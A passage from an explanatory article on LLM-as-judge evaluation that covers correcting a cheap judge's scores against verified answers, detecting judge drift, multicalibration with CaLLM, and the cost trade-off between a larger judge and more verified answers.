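Reusing one sample for five policies is an additional saving, because Dorner and colleagues don't assume transport. The method costs 8.8 times less than full verification for one policy and 14 times less for five. The 14-fold figure leaves out the transport tests, which would require verifying 50 to 200 answers from each of the other four policies. At GPT-5's price, these tests would add $0.44 to $1.76 and lower the saving to between 12-fold and 9-fold.

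Reusing a graded sample across policies matters much more with human graders. At $5 a judgment, grading 250 answers from each of five policies costs $6,250, while grading a single shared sample of 250 costs $1,250. The judge's $3.50 is negligible by comparison, and the main question is whether the calibration from the shared sample holds for all five policies.

### What a correction can't add

*Who Drifted* shows the difference between a generous judge and an uninformative one. It fitted corrections for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 600 answers from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers, and tested them on another 600. The verifier was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs eight times as much as Flash-Lite. Scores run from 0 to 1.

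| Quality | Judge's mean gap before correction | Correlation with the verifier | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 19% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 6% |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 49% |

The correction brought the mean gap close to zero for all five qualities, and most of the improvement came from subtracting a constant. For verbosity, the correction halved the typical error, but the judge's scores still predicted poorly which answers the verifier would rate as wordy. A straight-line correction doesn't change the correlation between the judge's and verifier's scores, so using a judge with a correlation of 0.23 reduces the number of verified answers needed by only about 5%. For helpfulness, the number could fall by almost a factor of three.

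A correction also goes out of date when the judge changes. When *Who Drifted* replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores for four of the five qualities rose by 0.02 to 0.07. A stricter prompt for the same model lowered four of them by 0.04 to 0.15. A change like this in a cheap judge would make every corrected average wrong by about the same amount. To catch such changes, *Who Drifted* keeps a fixed set of human-labelled answers and has the current judge regrade them regularly. Because the answers and labels never change, a shift in the scores must come from the judge. Regrading 200 answers detected the change of model in all 60 simulated runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries.

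### Correcting many groups at once

A judge can be right on average and still be too favourable to long answers and too harsh on short ones. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method for correcting such errors across many groups at once. It applies to comparisons in which the judge outputs its confidence that the first answer is better. CaLLM aims for multicalibration, which means that within every group, at each level of confidence, the judge's confidence matches the share of human votes for the first answer.

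CaLLM doesn't need a list of the groups. It turns both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style) and subtracts one from the other. A learning algorithm then learns to predict the judge's errors from that difference and the judge's confidence.

On five datasets, CaLLM reduced the largest group error by a median of 64% for answer position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for bias related to the judge's own model family. The best competing methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. Telling CaLLM which groups to correct reduced the errors further. It also raised accuracy on single comparisons by an average of 4.6 points. A correction based only on the judge's score couldn't reorder answers in this way, but the embeddings contain information that the score lacks.

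CaLLM needs far more labels than the other corrections to work well. Its largest gains came from the biggest datasets, where it learned from tens of thousands of human votes. On MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons, it only matched the most accurate competing method. It is also less reliable for rare groups, and it can miss biases that the embeddings don't reflect. A team with 250 verified answers would do better to correct the overall average and perhaps one or two large groups, such as long and short answers.

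### A larger judge or more verified answers

If the team needs the right verdict on single answers, or has to choose the best of several, more verified answers won't help much, because correcting the judge's average doesn't change its individual judgments. The team needs a better judge, which doesn't have to be a larger one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges on seven benchmarks and found that the content of the prompt mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Adding missing source material or instructions to the prompt is therefore worth trying first.

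If the team needs only an average, it can compare the two options by cost. On Landesberg's prompts, GPT-4.1-nano had a correlation of 0.49 with GPT-5.2, and GPT-5-mini had 0.84. Suppose each judge correlated as well with human graders as it did with GPT-5.2, and the team wants a margin of ±3 points on 5,000 answers, of which 70% are good. It would then need 712 verified answers with GPT-4.1-nano and 303 with GPT-5-mini, by the formula for the weighted correction. GPT-5-mini costs about $2.80 more for all 5,000 answers but saves 409 human judgments, or $2,045. It would be worth the price even if its advantage in correlation with human graders were much smaller.

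The result is different if GPT-5.2 is the verifier. It costs about half a cent per answer, so the 409 grades are worth only $2.00, less than the extra cost of the better judge. A cheap judge may not be worth using at all in this case. With the best split of the budget between judge and verifier, the cost of reaching a given margin, relative to using the verifier alone, is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ × √(judge's price / verifier's price)]²

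If a judge costs a sixteenth as much as the verifier and has a correlation of 0.47 with it, combining the two costs at least 1.00 times as much as using the verifier alone for the same precision, so the judge saves nothing. With a correlation of 0.9 at the same price, the minimum falls to 0.44 times.

A pilot of about 100 randomly chosen verified answers is enough for a first decision. The team can grade them with several judges, calculate each judge's correlation with the verifier, and use the formulas to find which combination costs least. It should do this separately for difficult prompts if it plans to report them separately. If even the largest judge has a low correlation, the money is better spent on verified answers. If the team compares several policies, it should include verified answers from each, because it can't tell from one policy's answers whether the calibration fails on the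 others.
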